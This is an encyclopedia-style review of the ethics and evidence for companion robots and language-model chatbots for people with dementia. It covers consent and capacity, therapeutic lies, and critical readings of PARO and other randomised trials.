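# The ethics of AI companions for people with dementia and other cognitive impairment

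## Dementia, mental capacity and companion machines

Companion machines for people with dementia are robots and computer programs that offer company, comfort or conversation. Care homes have used robot animals for about twenty years, most famously a furry robotic seal named PARO. More recently, companies have begun to offer programs that can hold an open-ended conversation, some of them built into robots. The ethical difficulty is that many people with dementia cannot reliably tell, or cannot remember from one hour to the next, that their companion is a machine. A purring robot cat may calm a frightened woman partly because she thinks it is a real cat, and she may be unable to consent to being comforted this way. Nurses, families and philosophers disagree about whether this is kind or deceitful.

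Most of the research concerns robot animals, which cannot speak, while most of the new products talk. The two need separate treatment because findings about a robot seal do not apply to a product that can hold a conversation and bring up the name of the user's daughter.

### Dementia and its neighbours

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, reasoning and daily functioning caused by brain disease. About 57 million people had it in 2021, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026), and nearly 10 million more develop it each year. Alzheimer's disease contributes to 60–70% of cases. Other causes include damage to the brain's blood vessels (vascular dementia) and abnormal protein deposits inside nerve cells (dementia with Lewy bodies), and many people have more than one. Dementia has no cure and gets worse over time.

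The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* divides Alzheimer's into clinical stages from 0 to 6, and only the last three count as dementia. In stage 4, mild dementia, a person may still drive or work but needs help with things like money and shopping. In stage 5, the person needs help to wash and dress, may start having trouble recognising family, and may become suspicious or agitated. By stage 6, the person depends on others for all basic care and speaks little.

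A person's abilities do not decline steadily as dementia progresses. People with Alzheimer's have good days and bad days, and the symptoms of Lewy body dementia can change dramatically within a single day. Even in the final stage, short periods of lucidity are common. What a person believes about a machine can also change from day to day. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia meeting robots. In one of them, a participant recognised a robotic cat as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others. The evidence on severe dementia is thin, since only 14 of the 26 studies reported how severe participants' dementia was, and in those only 13% of participants had severe dementia.

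Dementia also changes mood and behaviour. Behavioural and psychological symptoms include agitation, anxiety, depression, apathy, delusions, hallucinations, wandering, shouting and disturbed sleep. Within five years of diagnosis, 97% of people have had at least one, according to the systematic review *Factors Influencing the Implementation of Non‐Pharmacological Interventions for Behavioural and Psychological Symptoms*. Causes include changes in the brain, a carer's manner and unmet needs such as untreated pain. A companion robot can calm someone who is in pain without treating the pain. Most robot trials try to reduce these symptoms, and robots appeal because the alternative is often a drug. WHO advises carers to try non-drug approaches first, and to use antipsychotics such as risperidone only with caution and under close supervision.

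Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact. It corresponds roughly to stage 3 on the Alzheimer's scale, when a person takes longer over the household bills but still pays them. Many people with it know that something is wrong, though others have little insight, according to *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination*. *Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?* cites a meta-analysis of 66 studies in which 41.5% of people developed dementia, at about 11% a year. The review *Current Status of the Cognitive Impairment in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that 14% to 44% later return to normal. Someone at this stage can usually understand that a voice in a speaker comes from a program, and can decide whether she wants it. But she may still be talking to it if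 she later develops dementia.

Impairment after a stroke follows a different course. Depending on where the damage is, a stroke may impair language (aphasia), awareness of one side of space (neglect) or the ability to plan, as *A single-blind randomized trial on the efficacy of telerehabilitation* describes. The impairment also tends to improve. In *Longitudinal Trajectories of Global and Domain-Specific Cognition After Stroke*, Milosevich, Kusec and colleagues (2026) gave patients from an Oxford stroke unit a set of short tasks. On average, patients were impaired on 23% of the tasks soon after the stroke, 12% at six months and 8% two or more years on, and only about 5% of the group declined. Memory and language recovered most. These figures probably overstate recovery, since only 98 of the 866 patients first tested completed the last assessment. A larger pooled analysis that they cite, of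 more than 20,000 people, found that decline speeds up after a stroke. A survivor with aphasia may know that a robot is a robot but lack the words to refuse it, and an observer who judged her by her speech alone could easily mistake her for someone with dementia.

### Capacity, consent, assent and dissent

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, advise researchers never to end a sentence with the word "capacity", because "she lacks capacity" means little unless the speaker says what for. Their example is a woman who can decide whether to give a single interview about her day centre but cannot decide whether to enter a trial of an experimental drug. Riskier decisions require a higher standard of capacity. With companion machines, deciding to stroke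 a robot cat for ten minutes requires far less judgement than deciding to accept a device that records conversations in the person's bedroom and sends them to a company.

Largent and colleagues break capacity into four abilities. Comprehension is understanding the information, appreciation is seeing that it applies to oneself, reasoning is weighing the options, and choice is stating a preference consistently. With companion machines, a person can easily have comprehension without appreciation. A man may agree that robot cats run on batteries and still worry that the one on his knee has not been fed.

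A diagnosis of dementia does not settle whether someone has capacity, and generally neither does a score on a memory test. English law presumes that adults have capacity, as Joddrell, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain to community nurses in *Understanding capacity and decision-making issues in dementia care*. They add that a person may be able to make a decision at breakfast but not later the same day. Some of this fluctuation is predictable. *Common obstacles challenges and barriers*, guidance from the English health service trust Mersey Care, describes a person with dementia who does best in the morning, so an assessor can choose the hour. The person needs to remember the facts only long enough to decide, even if they forget them afterwards. This rule is sensible for a vaccination but fits a companion less well, because the person goes on living with the companion after forgetting what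 it is.

Consent is a voluntary and informed agreement by someone who has capacity for that decision. When someone lacks capacity, a surrogate, often a relative, decides for them and should, if possible, choose what they would have chosen. The person may still assent, which means agreeing in words or behaviour without giving legally valid consent, or dissent, which means refusing in words or behaviour. Largent and colleagues argue that assent requires some minimal understanding and is not enough without the surrogate's consent, whereas dissent requires no reason and generally no understanding. In their view, if dissent persists after a fair attempt to deal with whatever is upsetting the person, it should normally prevail over the surrogate's consent.

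Dissent is harder to recognise than to define. A patient who walks out of the room may be refusing, or may be agitated for some unrelated reason. *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* describes a specialist ward that tried out several technologies, where an assistant asked patients for spoken agreement and also read their faces and body language. In process consent, staff check again for consent at every encounter instead of relying on one signature. These practices developed in research and professional care, so a robot cat that a son orders online comes without them.

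### The machines, by what they can make a person believe

A plush toy doesn't move or respond, so if a person with dementia thinks it is alive, the belief doesn't come from anything the toy does. For that reason, researchers have used plush toys as the comparison when they test robot animals.

Robot animals add movement and sound. PARO is modelled on a baby harp seal and has artificial fur and sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and position. According to Sheffield Robotics' *Paro seal* page, it blinks and moves its head and limbs when handled, remembers how people have stroked it, and can learn a name. PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, told the Gulf Times that he chose a seal because people compared robot dogs and cats with real ones and expected too much of them, whereas they accepted the seal. Joy for All, a cheaper range, sells cats and dogs. Its cat purrs, meows, turns its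 head and rolls over to have its belly rubbed. The British charity Alzheimer's Society sells a similar cat that, according to its shop page, *Silver tabby cat robotic companion pet*, "looks, feels and sounds just like the real thing". These machines do not speak, so a person can believe that one is an animal, that it is hungry and that it likes her, but not that it has told her anything.

Humanoid robots can speak, mostly from a script. Pepper, which SoftBank Robotics launched in 2014, stands 1.2 metres tall and has a touchscreen on its chest. *Humanoid robots for psychological assessment in mild cognitive impairment* describes a set-up in which a therapist uses an app to trigger Pepper's questions, gestures and replies. Wang and colleagues review a study of NAO, a smaller humanoid, in which the researchers made the robot sway slightly while silent so that it would seem to breathe. Their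 review also covers Ryan, a robot with an animated female face and a script that includes a line about feeling hungry. One person with dementia said she would have liked to take Ryan out to dinner. A person can come to believe that a robot has thoughts and feelings, even though hardly anyone mistakes its plastic body for a human one.

A person out of sight decides what some machines say. In *Screening of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Conversations With Humanoid Robots*, older people chatted with Pepper while a hidden operator picked its topics and lines. Avatars, which are animated figures on a screen, can work the same way, as does Telenoid, a doll-like robot that carries a remote speaker's voice. In one Telenoid study, the researchers explained beforehand that somebody in another room would talk through it. In another, with three women who had moderate or severe dementia, the speakers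 often used a voice changer to sound more like a child. A person with dementia may be right that somebody is listening and answering but wrong about who it is.

The last type is the conversational companion that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. These companions need no script or operator, and many store details from earlier conversations and mention them later. A person can believe that such a companion knows her, has missed her since yesterday and has a life of its own between calls. Unlike a robot cat, it can tell her something false about itself, but it can also answer truthfully every time she asks what it is. A machine's body does not show whether it runs on a language model. *A social robot connected with chatGPT to improve cognitive functioning*, a study in autism, linked ChatGPT to Pepper, a robot that had previously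 relied on scripts.

This order reflects the opportunity for false beliefs, and nobody has measured whether such beliefs become more common in the same order. Wang and colleagues reviewed studies to find which design features mislead people with dementia, and concluded that the studies could not show this. Six of the 21 robots in their review could speak. Writers also disagree about what counts as deception. Wang and colleagues adopt the philosopher John Danaher's definition, under which a robot deceives when it creates a misleading impression through its signals. Others require that the person believe she is with a real animal or human being.

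### Answering a mistaken belief

Dementia carers dealt with false beliefs long before they had robots, and the usual responses have names. Reality orientation means correcting the person and reminding her of the facts. Validation means responding to the feeling behind a mistaken belief without correcting or endorsing the belief. A therapeutic lie is a falsehood told to a person with dementia for her benefit, not for the convenience of others. Suppose a resident asks whether anyone has fed the robot cat. A nurse using reality orientation would answer that the cat is a machine and does not eat. A nurse using validation might say "You take good care of him", and one telling a therapeutic lie might say "Yes, he had his dinner at five." Nurses and ethicists have argued for decades over when, if ever, therapeutic lies are acceptable.

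### Help, belief and permission

Any judgement about a particular machine depends on whether it helps the person, whether she holds a false belief about it, and who may decide for her. Writers often treat the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another.

Trials can test whether a companion machine helps by comparing agitation, mood or loneliness with and without it, but researchers can learn almost nothing from these trials about what people believe the machine is. A woman who cuddles PARO every afternoon may think it is a seal, or she may be enjoying a soft toy, as an adult is entitled to. In one study in Wang and colleagues' review, people with mild dementia chose to treat PARO as a real seal while knowing that it was a robot. To find out what someone believes, a researcher has to watch and ask more than once, since the answer may change by the next day.

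Good results also don't settle who may decide whether to use a companion robot. A robot that soothes most residents and deceives none of them is still an imposition on the one who keeps pushing it away. Outside care homes, the decision may fall to a single relative, with no colleague to question it. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026), a policy article, identifies three conditions that together make this question hard: cognitive decline weakens a person's ability to consent, much of her care takes place in a private home, and she comes to depend on others to interpret what the technology produces and act on it.

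## Randomised trials of companion robots

Researchers test whether a companion robot helps by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the robot. If the groups start out alike, a difference between them at the end probably comes from the robot. Researchers in this field often randomise whole care homes instead of individual residents, because residents share lounges and others soon use a robot given to one person. PARO, a robotic seal, has been tested in randomised trials far more than any other robot animal.

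### The Australian trial of PARO

The largest trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), included 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes in South-East Queensland. Nine homes received PARO, ten received a plush toy and nine continued usual care. The plush toy was a PARO with its robotic features disabled, so it looked and felt the same but did not move, cry or respond. Most residents had advanced dementia, and the average score on a 30-point test of cognition was about 7.

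In a trial by Moyle and colleagues, a research assistant handed each resident PARO, a robotic seal, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. The assistant recited a short introduction, then left the resident alone with PARO for 15 minutes. Earlier trials had used a facilitator to encourage people to play with PARO, so it was unclear whether the benefit came from the robot or the facilitator. Moyle and colleagues chose the afternoon because agitation tends to peak then. The assistants asked for verbal assent at every session, and residents in the PARO homes had on average about 26 of the 30 sessions.

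The team filmed each resident for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it, and coders timed how long the person looked at the seal, talked, smiled or showed agitation. Care staff also filled in the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, which records how often a resident showed each of 14 agitated behaviours over the past fortnight. Each behaviour is scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 14 to 70, and residents started at about 30.

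The table gives the results after ten weeks as effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. This lets readers compare results measured on different scales. By convention 0.2 is small, and Moyle and colleagues treated 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | PARO against plush toy | PARO against usual care | Plush toy against usual care |
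|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | PARO better, 0.61 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Talking | PARO better, 0.29 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Pleasure | no clear difference | PARO better, 0.20 | no clear difference |
| Time with a neutral expression | no clear difference | PARO better, 0.18 | toy better, 0.20 |
| Agitation on video | no clear difference | PARO better, 0.12 | no clear difference |
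| Agitation rated by staff | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

PARO beat the toy only at holding people's attention. If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.61 would mean that the average resident with PARO looked at the robot for longer than about 73% of the residents with the toy looked at the toy. The effect on agitation seen on video was much smaller. An effect of 0.12 would mean that the average resident with PARO was less agitated than about 55% of those receiving usual care, where 50% would mean no effect.

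The video ratings and the staff ratings of agitation disagree, partly because they cover different periods. Each video covered a 15-minute session with PARO, the robotic seal, while the staff scale covered two weeks, which included only an hour and a half with PARO. PARO could easily calm someone during a session without changing the rest of their day. Many staff also did not complete the scale, and the published change scores cover only 209 of the 415 residents. Moyle and colleagues filled gaps by carrying forward the last available score, which they acknowledge may have hidden a real difference.

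Another weakness is that each video coder rated only one group, to keep the coders unaware of the others, so a coder who was quick to see agitation would have affected only that group's scores. The coders did agree very closely when the team checked. The trial is good evidence that PARO pleases and slightly calms some people while they are holding it, but weak evidence of any other effect.

The effect also faded. In the first week, residents' pleasure score rose by 6.2 during sessions with PARO, compared with 0.7 with the toy. The rise with PARO shrank to 4.6 by week five and 2.7 by week ten. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found no lasting benefit on any measure. They also recorded more anger with PARO than with usual care in weeks one and five. In the videos, the anger came from a small group of residents and was not directed at the seal. Some were angry because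 PARO had interrupted what they were doing, some because other residents kept handling it, and some because the assistant took it away.

### Does the benefit depend on the robot seeming alive?

If a motionless toy seal comforts people about as well as a robotic one, the comfort does not seem to depend on lifelike behaviour. That somewhat weakens the argument, sometimes made by defenders of robot animals, that the comfort justifies a mistaken belief that the animal is alive.

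The trial supports this only in part, because finding "no clear difference" between PARO and the toy does not show that they were equal. On filmed agitation, PARO did better than the toy by 1.28 points, with a range of plausible values from 1.66 points worse to 4.21 points better. That range includes 3.33 points, PARO's advantage over usual care. PARO may therefore be no better than the toy at calming people, or it may beat the toy by as much as it beat usual care.

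The toy was also a realistic seal, and some residents may have taken it for a sleeping animal. The comparison therefore tested the effect of movement and sound, but not the effect of believing the seal was alive. To test that, Moyle and colleagues would have had to record what each resident thought the seal was and compare those who took it for an animal with those who did not.

Mervin, Moyle and colleagues calculated the costs of the same trial in *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018). Compared with usual care, PARO cost $50.47 more per resident and the toy $37.26 more, or $13.01 and $12.85 for each point of reduction on the staff-rated agitation scale. These figures imply reductions of about 3.9 points for PARO and 2.9 for the toy, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the cost per point is very uncertain. Mervin and colleagues still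 concluded that both were good value, since the estimated costs per point for group activities and sensory therapies are much higher. Moyle and colleagues advised that a soft toy may be suitable where money is short, and that PARO should be used when staff are busy, not to replace their time.

### Robot cats and dogs in Cornwall

A PARO costs about £5,000, and few care homes can afford several. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, tested the much cheaper Joy for All cats and dogs in eight care homes in Cornwall. In January 2020, four homes received one cat and one dog each, to use however they liked, while the other four waited. Of the 253 residents, 83 joined the part of the study that measured individuals. Thirty consented for themselves, and relatives or other representatives agreed for the other 53.

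The main outcome was the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a staff-rated list of behavioural and psychological symptoms scored from 0 to 120. After four months, the average score had fallen from 19.2 to 9.6 in the homes with robots and risen from 16.6 to 19.4 in the waiting homes. Delusions, depression, anxiety, elation and apathy all improved relative to the waiting homes. Agitation, the symptom that PARO researchers most often target, did not clearly improve, and neither did communication or challenging behaviour.

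This result deserves less trust than the Australian one, although the effect is far larger. The staff who scored the residents knew which homes had robots and had been using the robots themselves. The statistical test treated each resident as independent, though everyone in a home shared the same staff, routines and raters. With four homes in each group, one home doing unusually well that spring, or one generous rater, could change the overall result.

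A more serious problem is that 15 of the 41 participating residents in the robot homes died during the four months, compared with five of the 42 in the waiting homes. These were the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and several residents were handling the same two robots. After asking the homes, Bradwell and colleagues concluded that the robots had nothing to do with the deaths, but they advised assessing the infection risk of shared robots. The analysis left out everyone who had died, so it compares 26 survivors with 37. Bradwell and colleagues call this an intention-to-treat analysis, which normally means counting everyone who was randomised.

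The trial provides stronger evidence about how people use such robots when no researcher sets a timetable. Staff diaries recorded 516 hours of use over the four months, in stretches that averaged nearly four hours, and some residents kept a pet day and night. By the end of the study, all eight homes had robots. Staff judged that 46 of the 54 residents who had interacted with a robot had benefited and that one had been harmed. Another 22 residents had never interacted with a robot. Staff also reported jealousy and possessiveness. Bradwell and colleagues argue that there was no novelty effect, but they rely on staff accounts, whereas Moyle and colleagues filmed the decline in pleasure. Both could be right, because a resident who adopts a robot cat and keeps it on her bed may go on enjoying it long after someone who has scheduled 15-minute sessions with a robot seal has lost interest.

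### Trials at home, in day centres and in group homes

There is very little evidence from private homes. In *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia*, Liang, Piroth and colleagues (2017) recruited 30 pairs in Auckland, each a person with dementia and a family carer. Half of the pairs had a PARO at home for six weeks, and the person with dementia also joined group sessions with PARO at a day centre. In those sessions, people with PARO smiled more and talked more to staff. Their symptoms and stress hormones did not differ from those of the control group, but this is weak evidence that PARO has no effect on them. Liang and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect only an effect size of 1.15, and PARO's largest benefit in Queensland, for pleasure in the first week, was 0.78.

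*Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression in older adults* (Lim and Oh, 2025) reports a trial of PIO, a parrot-shaped robot with a built-in tablet that runs cognitive exercises. The trial included 66 people with mild to moderate dementia at two day centres in Daegu, South Korea. Over 12 sessions of 50 minutes, the robot group hatched their parrot from an egg, fed it, made it clothes and taught it words. Their average score on a 30-point cognitive test rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 in the control group. Depression did not clearly change.

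This is a big gain for six weeks, but it is not clear that the robot parrot caused it. The programme also included music, art, gymnastics and reminiscence, and three researchers ran it in groups of fewer than ten, while the control group received only usual care. A fair test of the robot would have given the controls the same classes without it. Lim and Oh call the trial double-blind because participants did not know which group they were in, but this is hard to believe because one group spent six weeks raising the parrot.

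The newest PARO trial is *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026). The pandemic ended the trial early, in March 2020, and its results appeared in February 2026. Staff in six Japanese group homes put PARO on a common-room table for an hour, either once or three times a week for a month, and left residents to interact with it as they liked. The analysis covered 85 people instead of the planned 147. Staff burden fell more in the three-times-a-week homes, by 3.29 points on a brief version of the inventory used in Cornwall. Residents' symptoms also fell more there, by 1.98 points, but this could have been due to chance.

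Inoue and colleagues had no group without a robot because they considered PARO's effectiveness already well supported, which the Australian trial gives reason to doubt. Inoue's team also excluded anyone who showed an aversion to PARO, which was considerate but means that the results apply only to people without that aversion. The two groups had very different average symptom scores at the start, 8.5 and 5.4. Takanori Shibata, who invented PARO, co-wrote the paper and lent the five robots for the Australian trial.

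### Who responds to PARO

Findings differ on which care home residents should be offered a robot. Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, reanalysed data from the 138 residents who had PARO in the Australian trial. Residents with less severe cognitive impairment showed more pleasure at week ten, and those who were both less impaired and less agitated looked at PARO more. Residents who were very agitated at the start were still very agitated at the end. Jones and colleagues recommended restricting PARO to people with low to moderate agitation.

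That recommendation goes further than the analysis supports. The analysis included only residents who had PARO, and people who are very agitated at the start of a trial will mostly be very agitated at the end, with or without a robot. To show that PARO works less well for very agitated people, Jones and colleagues needed to compare them with equally agitated people who had no PARO. The other links were weak, with starting agitation and cognition explaining 3% to 8% of the differences in how people responded.

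Liang and colleagues also found that people with less impairment responded better. But the review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* describes a study of group PARO sessions in which residents with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication. In Cornwall, the residents who took to the robot cats and dogs had much more severe dementia than those who ignored them, averaging 33 compared with 15 on a 54-point severity scale.

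These findings may conflict partly because the studies included people with different degrees of impairment. The Cornish homes included residents with little or no dementia, many of whom preferred games and conversation with other people. Almost no one in the Australian trial was so mildly affected. A robot animal may appeal least to the least impaired people, who have better company available, and to those too impaired to take much notice of it. No trial has set out to test this.

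### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one average, giving more weight to the more precise trials. Two recent ones found similar average effects of robots on agitation. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, concluded that robots reduce agitation, but Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, could not rule out that the effect was due to chance.

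| | Fan and colleagues | Kim and Jeon |
|---|---|---|
| Included | 15 papers, 705 people with dementia | 34 papers, 2,476 people, including children |
| Trials that measured agitation | 4, all of PARO | 4, all of PARO |
| Average effect on agitation | −0.36 | 0.32 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.56 to −0.17 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| 95% prediction interval | not given | −0.26 to 0.89 |

The signs differ only because Fan and colleagues report the change in agitation, so a negative number is an improvement, while Kim and Jeon code every outcome so that a positive number favours the robot. Both numbers are effect sizes like those in the Australian trial (one is a standardised mean difference, or SMD, and the other is Hedges' g). Scores on the staff-rated agitation scale in that trial had a standard deviation of about ten points, so an effect of 0.36 would be a difference of three or four points.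 That is roughly the change in score if one behaviour, such as shouting, went from the highest frequency on the scale to the lowest.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. Strictly, it comes from a method that would capture the true average in 95 out of 100 repetitions. Fan and colleagues' interval is entirely below zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Kim and Jeon's interval includes zero, so the true average could be a fairly large benefit, no benefit, or slight harm.

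The prediction interval is more useful to a care home manager because it gives the range of effects to expect in a new setting like hers. It is wider than the confidence interval because it includes the variation between settings as well as the uncertainty in the average. In Kim and Jeon's figures, the standard error of the average is about 0.12 and the variance between trials is 0.018. Combining the two gives √(0.12² + 0.018), or about 0.18. With only four trials the multiplier is 3.18, so the prediction interval is 0.32 plus or minus 0.58. In a new home, PARO might therefore reduce agitation a good deal or make it somewhat worse.

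Each review's agitation result comes from four trials of PARO with older people, so the children in Kim and Jeon's review, many of whom were autistic or in hospital, do not explain the disagreement. Both reviews include the Australian trial and a Norwegian one. Fan and colleagues also include two small pilots, one of them Liang's, while Kim and Jeon include a Spanish trial and an American one.

Most of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Fan and colleagues used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. Kim and Jeon allowed the true effect to vary and corrected for the small number of trials, which gave a multiplier of 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. With 1.96 and nothing else changed, their interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.56 and exclude zero. With only four trials, Kim and Jeon's caution seems right. Fan and colleagues also found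 signs of publication bias in the agitation results, meaning that trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, but correcting for it barely changed their estimate.

Kim and Jeon's figure is not very solid either. The American trial measured anxiety, not agitation, and its paper is inconsistent about whether scores went up or down. Without that trial, the average effect falls to 0.23. Fan and colleagues left it out of their agitation result, but their finding that robots reduce anxiety is based on only two trials, including this one. Kim and Jeon also count 271 residents in the Australian trial, although the published change scores on the staff scale cover only 139 of them.

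The two reviews also disagree about behavioural and psychological symptoms taken together, but in the opposite direction. Kim and Jeon found a significant benefit of 0.44, the only significant result among their seven outcomes, while Fan and colleagues found almost no effect, at −0.09. Much of this difference comes from how the outcomes were labelled. Kim and Jeon included agitation and anxiety scales in their general symptoms category, so all four trials in their agitation average also count towards this one. They call the result fragile because removing any one of five of its six trials makes it non-significant. They rated the certainty of this evidence low, and that of the other six outcomes, including agitation, very low.

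Neither review found a clear overall benefit for depression, quality of life or cognition. Fan and colleagues report that depression improved in trials lasting 12 weeks, which would be worth testing directly. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (Romeo, Conti and Di Nuovo, 2025) summarised 16 earlier reviews and found the most consistent benefits in emotional response and social interaction. Its method counts how many results favour the robot and ignores how large or reliable each one is, so it cannot give the size of the benefit. The finding still fits the Australian trial, where PARO did best at getting people to look and talk.

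### What these trials cannot show

Blinding keeps people from knowing who received the treatment, so that their hopes do not affect the results. This is nearly impossible with a robot, because the resident can see the seal and so can the nurse who later rates her mood. Kim and Jeon judged that none of the 34 trials they reviewed had a low risk of bias, and the lack of blinding was the most consistent reason. The best remedy so far is giving the control group a switched-off robot, so that both groups get a visitor and something to hold, but staff can still tell a moving seal from a still one.

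Most of the trials also measured outcomes for no more than 16 weeks, while a person with dementia may live with a robot cat for years. Five of the 18 robots in Cornwall broke or malfunctioned, and none of these trials measured how losing a companion robot affects a person who has grown attached to it.

Researchers also rarely treat people's beliefs about the robots as an outcome. In the Cornish interviews, staff mentioned 14 times that residents thought the pets were real, yet the delusion score in the robot homes fell almost to zero during the study. Apparently staff did not count this belief as a delusion, or it did not trouble anyone enough to score. A trial can therefore report fewer delusions in a home where several people believe that a machine is alive. Dignity is missing from the outcomes too. Staff in Cornwall raised the concern that the pets were infantilising, but no scale in the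 trial measured this.

In these trials, consent is a condition for taking part, and refusal is mostly recorded as missing data. In the Australian trial, 13 people in the PARO homes refused or were unavailable before the sessions began. Two of the 15 people in Liang's robot group did not want to join the day-centre sessions. Lim and Oh did not assess capacity to consent. They took a cognitive screening test as proof that participants could decide, but a test score does not establish capacity. Trials could record how often people push a robot away, and what staff do next, with little extra effort.

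## Early studies of talking AI companions and tests of their language models

Several randomised trials have tested robot seals with people with dementia. Talking companions have been tested much less, and those that run on large language models hardly at all. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, searched six databases for studies of chatbots, voice services and social robots published between 2010 and March 2026. They found 40 studies of people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, or their carers. Only eight were randomised trials, and 26 enrolled fewer than 30 participants. Eight studies used a language model or similar technology, but none was a trial large enough to show whether the system works better than usual care.

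Even the best results in the review provide little evidence about AI companions. The largest trial, with 274 participants, tested an automated education programme for family carers. Chan and colleagues call Lim and Oh's trial of the parrot robot the strongest evidence on cognition, but the robot's users also had music, art and gymnastics, which the control group did not.

A company selling a language-model companion for people with dementia therefore has no adequate trial in English-language journals to cite. The review excluded anything that was not peer reviewed, so the company may have its own figures, but families have no way to check them.

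### I-CONECT, a trial with human interviewers

The evidence for conversation as a treatment comes mainly from I-CONECT, a trial in which trained human interviewers video-called socially isolated people aged 75 and over. The calls lasted 30 minutes and took place four times a week for six months, then twice a week for another six. The control group had only a ten-minute phone call each week. Dodge, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Targeting Socially Isolated Older Adults*, report that the trial randomised 186 people, 100 with mild cognitive impairment and 86 with normal cognition, and none with dementia. After six months, people with mild cognitive impairment in the video-call group scored nearly two points higher than the controls on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test. The effect size was 0.73, which is large for a programme of this kind.

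The main analysis behind that result included only 56 of the 186 participants, 31 of whom had mild cognitive impairment, according to Alzforum's *A Chat Every Other Day Keeps Dementia at Bay?* These 56 had finished their six-month assessment before the pandemic forced the researchers to test people by phone, which ruled out the visual questions and made the scores hard to compare. People with normal cognition did not benefit on this test. The researchers also measured many secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of those gains may be due to chance. In a later analysis, *Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I-CONECT)*, Dodge, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that the top 30% of responders could delay cognitive decline by six months or more. The typical participant would gain less.

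If the finding holds up, it justifies offering isolated people with mild cognitive impairment regular conversation with a trained person. It does not show that a chatbot would have the same effect, or that people with dementia would benefit. It is also not good evidence about loneliness. The trial's main report, *Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Randomized Controlled Clinical Trial (I-CONECT) Among Socially Isolated Adults*, found that emotional well-being improved in both groups, so a short weekly call from a person may have improved mood as much as two hours of video chat.

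I-CONECT also tested almost the opposite kind of relationship from the one a commercial companion offers. A commercial companion usually has one name and one voice and becomes more familiar with use. Dodge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Trial (I-CONECT)*, explain that they rotated the interviewers every week so they could study "social bridging", which is contact with a variety of people, separately from "social bonding", which is closeness to a few.

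Researchers disagree about whether a machine could replace the interviewers. Hiroko Dodge, who led the trial, accepts that people need human contact for their emotional well-being, but she told Medical Xpress (2024) that for cognitive stimulation chatbots "might work as effectively as humans". Barry Greenberg of Johns Hopkins University, who discussed the results at a conference, thought the benefit came from human interaction and its full range of emotional expression. I-CONECT cannot show whether the benefit came from the mental effort of holding a conversation or from the presence of another person, because everyone who had the video calls got both.

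### AI-CONECT and its simulated patients

AI-CONECT is a chatbot that follows the I-CONECT conversation protocol, using a language model in place of the interviewer. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested it on "virtual users", AI replicas of people who took part in the original I-CONECT trial. The ratio of the user's talk to the chatbot's was 0.489 with AI-CONECT, about twice the 0.235 with ordinary ChatGPT. *ChatWise* (2025) describes a similar chatbot, which its developers tested on nine such replicas before any study with people. The developers also had a language model judge which conversations showed better listening, fluency and sense.

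Testing a chatbot on a replica is a sensible way to find bad prompts before an older person has to put up with them. The test shows that the developers got the chatbot to talk less and ask more questions. But a replica does not get tired or attached to the chatbot, and it has no memory that could improve or decline, so the test cannot measure anything that I-CONECT measured.

Massachusetts General Hospital plans to enrol 80 socially isolated people aged 75 and over in a chatbot trial between October 2026 and September 2028, according to Tundra Space's *AI-CONECT* listing, which listed the trial as not yet recruiting in August 2026. The trial aims at early prevention of dementia, so even a good result would not show what such a chatbot does for people who already have it.

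### Pilots and planned trials

MindTalker is one of the few language-model companions that people with dementia have used for more than a few sessions. Therapists helped design it, and it ran on GPT-4. Eight people with early-stage dementia used it for about a month and then gave interviews. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* that the participants enjoyed the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and stressed that it could not replace people. The pilot shows that some people with early dementia will use such a program and can explain what is wrong with it. With eight participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show whether MindTalker made anyone less lonely.

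Chan and colleagues' review describes another small study, of ten residents in long-term care. When the researchers upgraded their system to GPT-3.5, the average session grew from under three minutes to nearly 54, and six residents asked for more. Chan and colleagues treat this as a sign of engagement, not of benefit, which seems right, since a resident who talks for that long may be enjoying the conversation or may have lost track of time.

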